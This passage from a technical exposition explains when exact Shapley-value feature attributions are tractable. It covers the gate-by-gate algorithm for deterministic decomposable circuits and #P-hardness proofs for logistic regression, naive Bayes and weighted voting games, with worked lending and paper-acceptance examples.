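$$v(S\cup\{a,b\})-v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S\cup\{b\})+v(S)$$

which is zero if the effects of the two features simply add up. For larger sets the signs alternate in the same way. Barceló and colleagues compute simple interaction indices with a polynomial in two variables, one for the features inside the set and one for those outside. A set of $m$ features out of $n$ takes $(n-m+1)(m+1)$ averages. The converse carries over from single features under the same kind of condition, because a single feature is a set of size one.

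The Bernoulli interaction index of $m$ features can be computed from $2^m$ averages, however many features the model has. The pair of home and guarantor needs four averages. If income joins the coalition with probability 1/2, they are 3/4 with both features fixed at 1, 3/4 with either one fixed, and 9/16 with neither, so the index is $\frac34-\frac34-\frac34+\frac9{16}=-\frac3{16}$. The index is negative because an applicant who has one of the two features gains nothing from the other.

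## How does the exact algorithm for decision trees and Boolean circuits work?

The interpolation proof uses only averages of the model's output. When the model's internal structure is known and simple enough, an algorithm can compute the totals $v_k$ directly in a single pass over the model's parts, without solving a linear system. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, found such an algorithm for a family of Boolean circuits that includes binary decision trees. They first proved that it works for the uniform distribution and then extended it to all product distributions.

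Lundberg and co-workers had already published a polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees, but Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example where it does not return the scores as defined. The circuit algorithm computes the exact scores in polynomial time for trees with independent features, and it also works for models far more compact than trees.

### Knowledge compilation

The circuits come from knowledge compilation, a branch of AI that translates logical formulas into forms that make it easy to answer questions such as whether the formula can be true and how many assignments make it true. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, describe the aim as doing most of the computation once, in advance, so that each later question takes only polynomial time. They compare more than a dozen forms by how compact they are and which questions they make easy. The translation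 can take exponential time, as Kara and colleagues note, and its result can be exponentially larger than the original formula.

Here the formula is a classifier, and the questions are requests for explanations. Classifiers such as decision trees need almost no translation, but translating others, such as neural networks with binary weights, takes a lot of computation.

### Determinism, decomposability and smoothness

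A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. The bottom gates are either variable gates, one for each feature the circuit uses, or constant gates with the value 0 or 1. NOT, AND and OR gates are above them, and the top gate gives the output. One gate can feed several others, so a circuit can compute an intermediate result once and reuse it. The size $|C|$ of a circuit is its number of wires.

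An AND gate is decomposable if its inputs share no variables. An OR gate is deterministic if no assignment makes two of its inputs true. A circuit is decomposable if all its AND gates are decomposable, and deterministic if all its OR gates are deterministic.

These properties make averages easy to combine. Suppose every variable is 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The gate $x_1$ OR $x_2$ is not deterministic, and adding the averages of its inputs gives 1 instead of the correct 3/4. The circuit $x_1$ OR (NOT $x_1$ AND $x_2$) computes the same function with a deterministic OR gate, so adding gives the correct average, $\frac12+\frac14=\frac34$. Multiplying the averages of the inputs gives the correct average for $x_1$ AND $x_2$, which is decomposable, but it gives 1/4 instead of 0 for $x_1$ AND (NOT $x_1$), which is not.

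The third property is smoothness. An OR gate is smooth if all its inputs contain the same variables. The OR gate in $x_1$ OR (NOT $x_1$ AND $x_2$) is not smooth, because its first input does not contain $x_2$. Replacing that input with $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR NOT $x_2$) makes the gate smooth without changing the function. The same method makes any circuit smooth in polynomial time and preserves the other two properties.

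Decomposability is also easy to check, since it depends only on which variables lie below each gate. Determinism is harder to check because it depends on which assignments the inputs of a gate accept, and for this reason Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues (2024) call it a semantic condition in *A Circus of Circuits*. In practice, determinism usually follows from how the circuit is built, as with decision trees.

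### From decision trees to circuits

The translation of a binary decision tree starts at the leaves, which become constant gates. Take a node that tests $x$, and let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the circuits already built for its 0-branch and its 1-branch. The node becomes

$$(\text{NOT } x \text{ AND } C_0)\ \text{ OR }\ (x \text{ AND } C_1)$$

The OR gate is deterministic because $x$ cannot be both 0 and 1. The AND gates are decomposable as long as neither branch tests $x$ again. If a tree repeats a test, we can delete the repetition, because only one path leads to it and the earlier answer fixes the result. Each test adds at most five gates, so the translation takes linear time.

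For the lender's tree, which tests income, then the home, then the guarantor, the construction simplifies to $x_0$ AND ($x_1$ OR (NOT $x_1$ AND $x_2$)).

The same construction works for free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), in which no path tests a variable twice. These include ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), in which all paths test the variables in the same order. Where branches of a diagram merge, the circuit has a gate that feeds several others. The algorithm also covers deterministic and decomposable circuits in which NOT applies only to variables, known as deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF).

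Sharing nodes can make a diagram much smaller than a decision tree. The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its variables are 1. Changing any variable changes the output, so every path in a decision tree for parity must test all $n$ variables, and the tree has $2^n$ leaves. After each variable, a diagram can merge all paths with an even number of ones so far, and all paths with an odd number, so it needs one test node for the first variable and two for each later one. For 20 variables, the diagram has 39 test nodes, while the tree has more than a million leaves.

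An ordered diagram can still be large if its variables are in a bad order. Darwiche and Marquis give the example of checking whether $x_i$ equals $y_i$ for each of $n$ pairs. In the order $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$ the diagram is small, because it tests one pair at a time. If all the $x$ variables come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for each of their $2^n$ combinations before it reaches the first $y$.

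General circuits are even more compact. In a diagram, one input of every AND gate is a single variable or its negation, whereas a decomposable circuit can split a problem into two large independent parts. Darwiche and Marquis cite a function that has a small d-DNNF but requires an exponentially large free diagram. A polynomial-time algorithm for circuits therefore works on classifiers that would be too large to write down as trees or free diagrams.

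### The algorithm, gate by gate

Let $p_j$ be the probability that feature $j$ equals 1, and let $e_j$ be its value in the instance we want to explain. For each gate $g$ and each size $\ell$, the algorithm computes

$$\alpha_g^\ell=\sum_{|S|=\ell}\mathbb{E}(g\mid S)$$

where $S$ runs over sets of variables below $g$, and $\mathbb{E}(g\mid S)$ is the average output of $g$ when the features in $S$ have their observed values and the rest are random. At the output gate, these numbers are the totals $v_k$ of the previous section.

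It is convenient to store the numbers for one gate as the coefficients of a polynomial:

$$A_g(z)=\sum_\ell\alpha_g^\ell z^\ell$$

The algorithm first replaces every AND or OR gate with more than two inputs with a chain of two-input gates. It then works up from the bottom of the circuit, computing each gate's polynomial from the polynomials of its inputs.

A constant gate with value $a$ has no variables below it, so its polynomial is $a$. A variable gate for feature $j$ has two possible sets $S$. Its average is $p_j$ when $S$ is empty and the observed value $e_j$ when $S=\{j\}$, so its polynomial is $p_j+e_jz$.

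**NOT.** If $g$ is the negation of $h$, then $\mathbb{E}(g\mid S)=1-\mathbb{E}(h\mid S)$ for every $S$. With $m$ variables below the gate, there are $\binom{m}{\ell}$ sets of size $\ell$, so

$$\alpha_g^\ell=\binom{m}{\ell}-\alpha_h^\ell$$

In polynomial form this is $(1+z)^m-A_h(z)$. The step needs none of the special properties.

**OR.** Let the inputs be $g_1$ and $g_2$. By determinism, at most one of them is 1, so the gate's output equals the sum of their outputs, and its average is the sum of their averages. If the gate is also smooth, both inputs have the same sets $S$ of each size, and we simply add:

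$$\alpha_g^\ell=\alpha_{g_1}^\ell+\alpha_{g_2}^\ell$$

Without determinism we would have to subtract the average of the product $g_1g_2$, which the stored numbers do not provide.

**AND.** The output is the product of the inputs' outputs. If the gate is decomposable, the inputs depend on separate groups of variables. Every set $S$ then splits in exactly one way into a part $S_1$ below $g_1$ and a part $S_2$ below $g_2$. Since the features are independent, so are the two inputs, and the average of their product is the product of their averages:

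$$\mathbb{E}(g\mid S)=\mathbb{E}(g_1\mid S_1)\,\mathbb{E}(g_2\mid S_2)$$

Summing over all sets of size $\ell$ gives a convolution:

$$\alpha_g^\ell=\sum_{a+b=\ell}\alpha_{g_1}^a\,\alpha_{g_2}^b$$

This is the rule for multiplying polynomials, so $A_g=A_{g_1}A_{g_2}$. It is the only step that relies on the product distribution to combine averages.

Arenas and colleagues also show how to skip the smoothing. Suppose $g_1$ is an input to an OR gate and lacks $r$ of the variables below that gate. Smoothing would use an AND gate to join $g_1$ to a circuit that contains those $r$ variables and always outputs 1. That circuit's polynomial is $(1+z)^r$, so we can multiply $A_{g_1}$ by $(1+z)^r$ without changing the original circuit.

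To score feature $i$, we run the pass twice, once with its variable gates replaced by the constant 1 and once with the constant 0. Neither replacement destroys determinism or decomposability. Call the resulting output coefficients $\gamma_k$ and $\delta_k$. As in the interpolation proof, knowing feature $i$ changes the total for size $k$ by a multiple of $\gamma_k-\delta_k$. The factor is $1-p_i$ if $e_i=1$ and $-p_i$ if $e_i=0$, so in both cases it is $e_i-p_i$, and the score is

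$$\phi_i=(e_i-p_i)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\,(\gamma_k-\delta_k)$$

The original version for the uniform distribution counted inputs instead of summing averages. For each gate, it counted the accepted inputs that agree with the instance on exactly $k$ features. These counts contain the same information, because an accepted input that agrees with the instance on $k$ features contributes to $\binom{k}{\ell}$ of the sets of size $\ell$. Summing averages has the advantage of working for any probabilities.

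### Should the paper be accepted?

Arenas and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a classifier for papers submitted to a conference. Its four features record whether a paper follows the guidelines (fg), has a deep theoretical result (dtr), proposes a new framework (nf) and has nice applications (na). The circuit is

fg AND (dtr OR (NOT dtr AND nf AND na))

One example circuit accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and has either a deep result (dtr) or both a new framework and nice applications. The OR gate is deterministic because one input requires dtr and the other excludes it. The circuit is also decomposable because no AND gate has the same variable in two inputs.

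All 16 kinds of paper are equally likely. The paper to explain follows the guidelines and has a new framework and nice applications, but no deep result, so fg = 1, dtr = 0, nf = 1 and na = 1. The classifier accepts it.

To score the new framework, we compute the polynomials with nf fixed at 1 and at 0:

| Part of the circuit | nf fixed at 1 | nf fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| fg | $\frac12+z$ | $\frac12+z$ |
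| dtr | $\frac12$ | $\frac12$ |
| NOT dtr | $\frac12+z$ | $\frac12+z$ |
| na | $\frac12+z$ | $\frac12+z$ |
| NOT dtr AND nf AND na | $\frac14+z+z^2$ | $0$ |
| dtr OR (NOT dtr AND nf AND na) | $\frac34+\frac32z+z^2$ | $\frac12+\frac12z$ |
| Whole circuit | $\frac38+\frac32z+2z^2+z^3$ | $\frac14+\frac34z+\frac12z^2$ |

The polynomial for dtr has no $z$ term because the paper's observed value for dtr is 0. The NOT gate turns this polynomial into $(1+z)-\frac12=\frac12+z$. At the OR gate, dtr does not depend on na, so we multiply dtr's polynomial by $1+z$ before adding.

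The difference between the two polynomials in the last row is

$$\frac18+\frac34z+\frac32z^2+z^3$$

With four features, the Shapley weights for sizes 0 to 3 are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. The factor $e_i-p_i$ is $1-\frac12=\frac12$, so the score of the new framework is

$$\frac12\Big(\frac14\cdot\frac18+\frac1{12}\cdot\frac34+\frac1{12}\cdot\frac32+\frac14\cdot1\Big)=\frac{15}{64}$$

Repeating the calculation for the other features gives all four scores:

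| Feature | $e_i-p_i$ | Difference of the two polynomials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fg | $\frac12$ | $\frac58+\frac74z+2z^2+z^3$ | 23/64 |
| dtr | $-\frac12$ | $\frac38+\frac54z+z^2$ | −9/64 |
| nf | $\frac12$ | $\frac18+\frac34z+\frac32z^2+z^3$ | 15/64 |
| na | $\frac12$ | $\frac18+\frac34z+\frac32z^2+z^3$ | 15/64 |

The scores sum to 44/64, or 11/16, as efficiency requires. The classifier accepts five of the 16 kinds of paper (the four with fg and dtr both equal to 1, and the one we are explaining), so the total must be $1-\frac5{16}=\frac{11}{16}$.

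The score for dtr is negative even though the classifier would have accepted this paper with or without a deep result. The score also averages over situations where nf and na are not both known, when learning that a paper lacks a deep result makes acceptance less likely.

### Running time

AND gates take the most computation. At each one, the algorithm multiplies two polynomials with at most $|X|$ coefficients each, where $|X|$ is the number of features. This takes at most about $|X|^2$ steps, so the version without explicit smoothing computes one feature's score in time $O(|C|\,|X|^2)$, if each arithmetic operation counts as one step. Smoothing the circuit first could multiply both its size and this bound by $|X|$.

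For a circuit with 1,000 wires and 50 features, $|C|\,|X|^2$ is 2.5 million. Scoring every feature separately multiplies the work by 50, which a computer can still handle easily.

The algorithm's running time depends on the size of the circuit, so the algorithm is fast only when the classifier has been translated into a small circuit. If the smallest suitable circuit has $2^{50}$ wires, even an algorithm that is linear in the number of wires is too slow to be practical.

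### Features with more than two values

Arenas and colleagues extend the algorithm to features with any finite number of values. A variable gate now tests whether a feature has a particular value, for example whether education equals "degree". If the tested value has probability $q$, the gate's polynomial is $q+z$ when the instance has that value and $q$ when it doesn't. The rules for NOT, OR and AND stay the same.

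In the final step, the feature we are scoring can take more than two values when it is unknown, so we run one pass for each value and average the results, weighting them by the values' probabilities. An education feature with four levels would need four passes instead of two.

Practical decision trees often test a numerical feature against thresholds, and a path may test the same feature more than once. For example, it may test whether income exceeds 30,000 and later whether it exceeds 50,000. Translating those tests one by one would put income on both sides of an AND gate. To avoid this, we divide income into the intervals between the tree's thresholds and treat each interval as one value. We can then write each path to a leaf as an AND with one input per feature, where each input is an OR over the values the path allows for that feature. These OR gates are deterministic because a feature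 has only one value, and the AND is decomposable because each feature appears in just one input. An OR over the accepting leaves completes the circuit, and it is deterministic because every instance reaches exactly one leaf.

The algorithm requires an output of 0 or 1, but it extends to trees that predict numbers because Shapley values are linear in the model. Such a tree is a weighted sum of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each leaf, with the leaf's prediction as the weight. We can compute the Shapley values for each classifier and add them up using the same weights.

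### What happens without one of the properties

Bertossi and colleagues' method for recovering the number of accepted inputs from the Shapley scores works for any Boolean classifier under the uniform distribution. The conference classifier's scores sum to 11/16, so it accepts $16\,(1-\frac{11}{16})=5$ inputs. Arenas and colleagues conclude that computing Shapley scores is at least as hard as model counting for any class of classifiers that are quick to run, whichever instance is explained.

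They use this to show that neither determinism nor decomposability alone is enough. Counting the satisfying assignments of arbitrary Boolean circuits is #P-hard. By De Morgan's laws, $a$ AND $b$ is the same as NOT (NOT $a$ OR NOT $b$), so we can rewrite any circuit without AND gates in linear time. The new circuit is trivially decomposable because decomposability only restricts AND gates. A fast algorithm for decomposable circuits would therefore solve the counting problem for all circuits. Removing the OR gates in the same way makes the circuit trivially deterministic. Computing Shapley scores is thus #P-hard for circuits with only one of the two properties, even under the uniform distribution.

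The problem remains hard even if NOT can apply only to variables, so its difficulty doesn't depend on how this proof uses NOT gates. We can see why from familiar kinds of model.

A formula in disjunctive normal form can be decomposable without being deterministic. Each of its ANDs joins variables or negated variables, and the formula is decomposable once repetitions and contradictory ANDs are removed, because no variable then occurs twice in the same AND. Its OR gate need not be deterministic, because one assignment can satisfy several ANDs. In ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR $x_3$, adding the averages of the two parts gives $\frac14+\frac12=\frac34$, but the correct average is $\frac58$, because the sum counts twice the assignment in which all three variables are true.

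In this small case, we can repair the formula by writing ($x_1$ AND $x_2$ AND NOT $x_3$) OR $x_3$. With many overlapping ANDs, such repairs can make the formula exponentially long. Since model counting for DNF formulas is #P-hard, the lower bound implies that computing their exact Shapley scores is #P-hard too. Even approximating the scores is hard, as a later section explains.

Formulas in conjunctive normal form are just as hard. The negation of a CNF formula is a DNF formula of the same size, and negating a classifier only reverses the sign of every Shapley score, because it replaces $f$ with $1-f$. Bertossi and colleagues showed that the problem is hard even when each clause contains only two variables, both unnegated.

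Unrestricted binary decision diagrams show why determinism alone is not enough. Darwiche and Marquis translate any CNF formula into such a diagram in polynomial time by building a small diagram for each clause and connecting the "true" end of one to the start of the next. Each node sends an input in only one direction, so the corresponding OR gates are deterministic. But different clauses can test the same variable, so a path may test it repeatedly, and the AND gates are not decomposable. A fast Shapley algorithm for these diagrams could be used to count the satisfying assignments of any CNF formula. Shapley values are easy to compute for free diagrams because no path may test a variable twice.

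If NOT applies only to variables, decomposability lets us check whether a circuit has any satisfying assignment by working up from the bottom. An OR gate can be true if one of its inputs can, and an AND gate can be true if both of its inputs can, because inputs that share no variables cannot conflict. However, this check doesn't determine how often a gate is true, which Shapley scores depend on.

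Compiling hard formulas in advance does not avoid the problem in general, even with unlimited compilation time. Darwiche and Marquis show that some families of CNF and DNF formulas have no d-DNNF of polynomial size unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that all its levels above some point are equal. Complexity theorists consider a collapse very unlikely. For such formulas, the compiled circuit would be too large for the algorithm to be useful.

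## Why is logistic regression hard to explain exactly when linear regression is easy?

A linear regression with weights $w_i$ and independent features has the Shapley scores $\phi_i=w_i\big(x_i-\mathbb{E}(Z_i)\big)$, which Van den Broeck and colleagues credit to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The formula holds because learning the value of feature $i$ changes the expected output by the same amount, whatever else is known.

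Logistic regression computes the same kind of weighted sum and then turns it into a probability with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

$$f(z)=\sigma\Big(w_0+\sum_j w_jz_j\Big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

In logistic regression, the weighted sum is the log-odds of the prediction, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. The model differs from linear regression only in applying a sigmoid to this sum, which is enough to make computing exact Shapley values #P-hard.

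### What the sigmoid changes

The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Raising the log-odds from −5 to 5 raises the probability from 0.007 to 0.993, but raising them from 15 to 25 adds less than a millionth. A feature with weight 10 can therefore change the probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on the other features, so the average over subsets no longer reduces to a single term.

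The model's average output also becomes harder to compute. For linear regression, filling in each feature's mean gives the exact average, but *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this shortcut fails for logistic regression. Take a single feature with weight 4 and no intercept, equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The two possible outputs are 0.5 and 0.982, so the average is 0.741, but filling in the mean gives $\sigma(2)=0.881$. The shortcut overestimates here because the sigmoid curve bends downwards above 1/2. It underestimates when all the possible outputs are below 1/2.

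A problem can still be easy when one shortcut fails, so hardness needs a separate proof. Khosravi and colleagues proved that computing the average prediction of a logistic regression model is NP-hard for a certain family of distributions with dependent features. Van den Broeck and colleagues then proved that it is #P-hard even under the uniform distribution, where the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

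### Counting partitions with a logistic regression

The proof starts from the number partitioning problem, where we must decide whether natural numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-complete, and counting its solutions is #P-hard. We can assume that the numbers add up to an even total $2c$, since an odd total has no solutions. A solution is then a set $S$ whose numbers add up to $c$, so each split counts twice, once for each of its two groups.

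The proof builds a logistic regression with one binary feature per number and the weights

$$w_i=mk_i,\qquad w_0=-mc-\frac m2$$

where $m$ is a number to be chosen later. An input selects the set $S$ of features that equal 1, and its log-odds are

$$m\Big(\sum_{i\in S}k_i-c-\frac12\Big)$$

The sum is a whole number, so the log-odds are never between $-m/2$ and $m/2$. If $m$ is large, the output is almost 1 when the sum exceeds $c$ and almost 0 otherwise.

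Now pair each set with its complement. If $S$ adds up to $c$, so does its complement, and both outputs are almost 0. Otherwise exactly one of the two sets has a sum above $c$, and the two outputs add up to almost 1. If $|P|$ is the number of solutions, then about $(2^n-|P|)/2$ of the $2^n$ inputs have an output near 1. Therefore

$$|P|\approx 2^n-2^{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}(f)$$

To make this exact, let $\varepsilon=1/2^{n+3}$ and choose $m$ so that $2\sigma(-m/2)\le\varepsilon$ and $1-\sigma(m/2)\le\varepsilon$. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that

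$$|P|=\left\lceil 2^n-\frac{2^{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}(f)}{1-\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

The expression inside the brackets is a lower bound on $|P|$. An upper bound, $2^n(1+\varepsilon)-2^{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}(f)$, exceeds it by less than 1, so $|P|$ is the only whole number between them.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, we have $c=3$ and $\varepsilon=1/64$, and $m=10$ is large enough. The weights are 10, 20 and 30, and the intercept is −35.

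| Numbers selected | Sum | Log-odds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −35 | 0.0000 |
| 1 | 1 | −25 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 2 | −15 | 0.0000 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0.0067 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | −5 | 0.0067 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 2, 3 | 5 | 15 | 1.0000 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 25 | 1.0000 |

The average output is about 0.3758. The formula gives $8-16\times0.3758\times\frac{64}{63}\approx1.89$, which rounds up to 2. The upper bound is about 2.11. The two solutions are $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$.

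This model is a smoothed version of the earlier lender's rule (an income and either a home or a guarantor), with weights of 30 for income, 20 for a home and 10 for a guarantor. The exact rule's average was 3/8, or 0.375.

Since the average output follows from the Shapley scores, computing the scores of a logistic regression is #P-hard too.

### What the proof rules out

The proof requires a very precise value of the average output, $\mathbb{E}(f)$. The quantity $2^n-2^{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}(f)$ differs from $|P|$ by at most 1/8. If we replace $\mathbb{E}(f)$ with an estimate whose error is below $1/2^{n+3}$, the total error stays below 3/8, so rounding to the nearest whole number still gives $|P|$. This means the estimate's error must be below 1/64 for three numbers and below about $10^{-16}$ for fifty.

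A rough estimate is much easier to compute. Averaging the model's output over 10,000 random inputs typically gives an answer within 0.01 of the truth, however many features there are. That is often accurate enough to explain a loan decision, but not to count the partitions of fifty numbers. The theorem rules out computing the answer exactly or to about $n$ binary digits, but not estimating it this way.

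The sigmoid of any nonzero fraction is irrational, so no algorithm can write out the exact average as a fraction, even when all the weights are fractions. The solver can instead return a polynomial number of binary digits. The proof still works because of the same margin for error, which makes $n+3$ correct digits of the average enough. If the solver returns Shapley scores, it has to supply a few more digits, since the errors in the scores add up.

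The proof also needs very large weights, which come mainly from the numbers $k_i$. Number partitioning is hard only if the numbers can have more and more digits as the list grows. The factor $m$ contributes much less, since $m=1.39\,(n+4)$ is always large enough. For fifty numbers of about fifteen digits each, the weights would be around $10^{17}$, whereas logistic regressions fitted to yes-or-no features usually have weights of one or two digits.

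### Naive Bayes classifiers

A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each feature value is within each class, treats the features as independent within a class, and applies Bayes' rule. For two classes, its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid 1)}{P(x_i\mid 0)}$$

This is a constant plus one term per feature, so when the features are binary, the predicted probability has the form of a logistic regression. In an example from Khosravi and colleagues, the two classes are equally likely. The first feature equals 1 with probability 0.8 in class 1 and 0.3 in class 0, and the second equals 1 with probability 0.45 in class 1 and 0.5 in class 0. The equivalent logistic regression has weights 2.23 and −0.20 and intercept −1.16.

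To transfer the hardness result, we need to translate in the opposite direction, from logistic regression to naive Bayes. Khosravi and colleagues show that this is always possible. We can choose the feature probabilities in class 1 freely, and the weights then determine everything else. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that computing exact scores is also #P-hard for naive Bayes classifiers. The features still follow a product distribution here. A later section covers the separate problem of using naive Bayes as the feature distribution.

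The translation takes polynomial time only if the classifier stores the logarithms of its probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. A weight of $10^{17}$ corresponds to an odds ratio of $e^{10^{17}}$, which would take more than $10^{16}$ digits to write out in full.

### Threshold classifiers and voting games

Many classifiers output a decision instead of a probability. A threshold classifier outputs 1 if the weighted sum reaches a quota $q$ and 0 otherwise. The partition argument is simpler for threshold classifiers because it has no error term. With weights $k_i$ and quota $c+1$, the classifier accepts exactly $(2^n-|P|)/2$ inputs, so $|P|=2^n-2^{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}(f)$. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, it accepts three of the eight inputs, so $|P|=8-6=2$.

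Game theorists had long studied the same function as a model of voting. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, such as a number of votes or shares. A coalition wins and has value 1 if its total weight is at least $q$; otherwise it loses and has value 0. A player's Shapley value in this game is called the Shapley–Shubik index. It is the proportion of orderings in which the player's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. This index equals the corresponding feature's baseline score for a threshold classifier when the input is all ones and the reference input is all zeros.

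The lender's rule is the game with weights 3, 2 and 1 and quota 4. Income is decisive in four of the six orderings, and the home and the guarantor are decisive in one each, so the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The home and the guarantor have equal power even though the home has twice the weight.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* gives a more extreme example, in which one player has weight 1, the other $n-1$ players have weight 10, and the quota is $5n-4$. With three players, the quota is 11 and any two players win, so all three have equal power. With four players, the quota is 16. Any two large players still win, but the small player never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so it has no power. The index depends on exactly which totals the weights can form, as number partitioning does.

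*On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) proved that computing the Shapley–Shubik index is #P-complete, meaning that it is #P-hard and that computing the index multiplied by $n!$ is a counting problem in #P. Prasad and Kelly had proved in 1990 that computing the Banzhaf index is #P-complete. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) showed that computing the Shapley–Shubik index remains complete under a stricter kind of reduction, and that comparing a player's power in two voting games is complete for PP, a class of yes-or-no problems closely related to #P.

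How hard Shapley values are to compute depends on the game. Machine learning papers still cite the 1994 theorem as evidence that they are hard in general; *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) is a recent example. But the main example in Deng and Papadimitriou's own paper is a game on a graph whose Shapley values are easy to compute. A coalition's value is the total weight of the edges between its members, so each edge's weight is split equally between its two ends.

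### When the weights are small whole numbers

If the weights are small whole numbers, many coalitions have the same total, and we can count them in groups. To find the index of player $p$, let $N(k,j)$ be the number of coalitions of $k$ other players with total weight $j$. Start with only the empty coalition, so $N(0,0)=1$ and all other entries are 0. Then add the other players one at a time. A player with weight $w$ either stays out or joins, so each entry changes as follows:

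$$N(k,j)\;\leftarrow\;N(k,j)+N(k-1,\,j-w)$$

Player $p$ is decisive when the players who arrived earlier have a total weight between $q-w_p$ and $q-1$. The index is therefore

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\sum_{j=q-w_p}^{q-1}N(k,j)$$

For income in the lending game, the other weights are 2 and 1. The finished table has one coalition of size 0 with weight 0, two of size 1 with weights 1 and 2, and one of size 2 with weight 3. Income has weight 3 and the quota is 4, so income is decisive for coalitions with total weight from 1 to 3. These are all the coalitions except the empty one, so income's index is $2\cdot\frac16+\frac13=\frac23$.

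Filling the table takes about $n^2q$ steps. With 50 players and a quota of 5,000, this is 12.5 million steps, compared with about $10^{15}$ coalitions. Repeating this for every player would take about $n^3q$ steps. *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games* (Uno, 2003) reduced the total for all players to $n^2q$. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) reduced it to $nq\log q$ by multiplying polynomials with the fast Fourier transform.

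None of this contradicts the hardness theorem. A 50-digit quota fits on one line, but the table would need about $10^{50}$ columns. The algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but not in their number of digits.

The same table works for explanations with random features. If every feature equals 1 in the input to be explained, a known feature adds 1 to the size and its weight to the total. An unknown feature adds nothing to the size, and adds its weight to the total only with probability $p_j$. The entries become sums of probabilities instead of counts. For income in the lending example, the entries at totals from 1 to 3 sum to 3/4, 2 and 1 for sizes 0, 1 and 2. Interpolation gave the same three sums earlier, so the score is again 11/24.

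For logistic regression, we multiply each column by the change in the sigmoid's output when feature $i$ goes from 0 to 1 at that column's total. If the weights are small whole numbers, this gives the scores to any polynomial number of digits in polynomial time.

Fitted weights are rarely whole numbers, but we can round them to three decimal places and count in thousandths. With 30 binary features and weights between −5 and 5, the weighted sum then has at most 150,001 possible values. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so rounding the weights and the intercept changes the predicted probability by less than 0.004. Rounding is riskier for a threshold classifier, because a small change in a weight can reverse the decision for inputs whose weighted sum is near the quota.

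### Explaining the log-odds instead

The log-odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. If we explain the log-odds instead of the probability, the closed formula for linear regression applies, and each score takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, derive the corresponding formula for naive Bayes:

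$$\phi_i=\log\frac{P(x_i\mid1)}{P(x_i\mid0)}-\mathbb{E}\Big(\log\frac{P(Z_i\mid1)}{P(Z_i\mid0)}\Big)$$

If the classifier gives its features different weights, each feature's score is multiplied by that feature's weight. Computing the scores takes time proportional to the total number of feature values. The derivation averages each unknown feature over its own distribution in the population, so the scores are interventional. Conditional scores can differ, because features that are independent within each class are usually dependent across the whole population.

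Only the first term of the formula depends on the person being explained, so the distance between two people's explanations is the same whether or not we subtract the average (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026, *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*).

The smoothed lending model shows how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. For an applicant who has all three features, the scores are:

| Feature | Score for the log-odds | Score for the probability |
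|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 0.456 |
| Home | 10 | 0.085 |
| Guarantor | 5 | 0.083 |
| Total | 30 | 0.624 |

The log-odds scores split the difference between the applicant's log-odds of 25 and the average of −5. They measure the strength of the evidence, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7, whatever the starting odds. On this scale, the home counts twice as much as the guarantor.

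The probability scores divide up the difference between a probability of almost 1 and the average of 0.376. They measure changes in the chance of approval, so further evidence adds little once approval is nearly certain. The home and the guarantor score almost the same because either is enough for an applicant with an income. The log-odds scores also start from a different baseline, because average log-odds of −5 correspond to a probability of only 0.007 rather than 0.376.

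We cannot convert log-odds scores into probability scores, because two models can have the same log-odds scores but different probability scores. Suppose the lender lowers the intercept from −35 to −55, so that applicants need all three features. The log-odds scores are still 15, 10 and 5, because the intercept cancels out, but the probability scores are now all about 0.29.

Giving the converter the full model as well would remove this ambiguity, but the conversion would then be #P-hard. This is because log-odds scores are easy to compute, so a fast converter would give a fast algorithm for the probability scores.

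When the features are binary and independent, a feature's log-odds score has the same sign as its probability score, because the sigmoid always increases. Someone who only wants to know whether owning a home helped or hurt an applicant can therefore use the easy formula, but finding out how many percentage points it contributed requires the probability score.

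## How hard are neural networks and voting ensembles to explain exactly?

A single neuron with a sigmoid activation is a logistic regression, so a fast exact method for any class of neural networks that includes such single-neuron networks would also work for logistic regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that computing Shapley scores for sigmoid networks is #P-hard when the features are independent.

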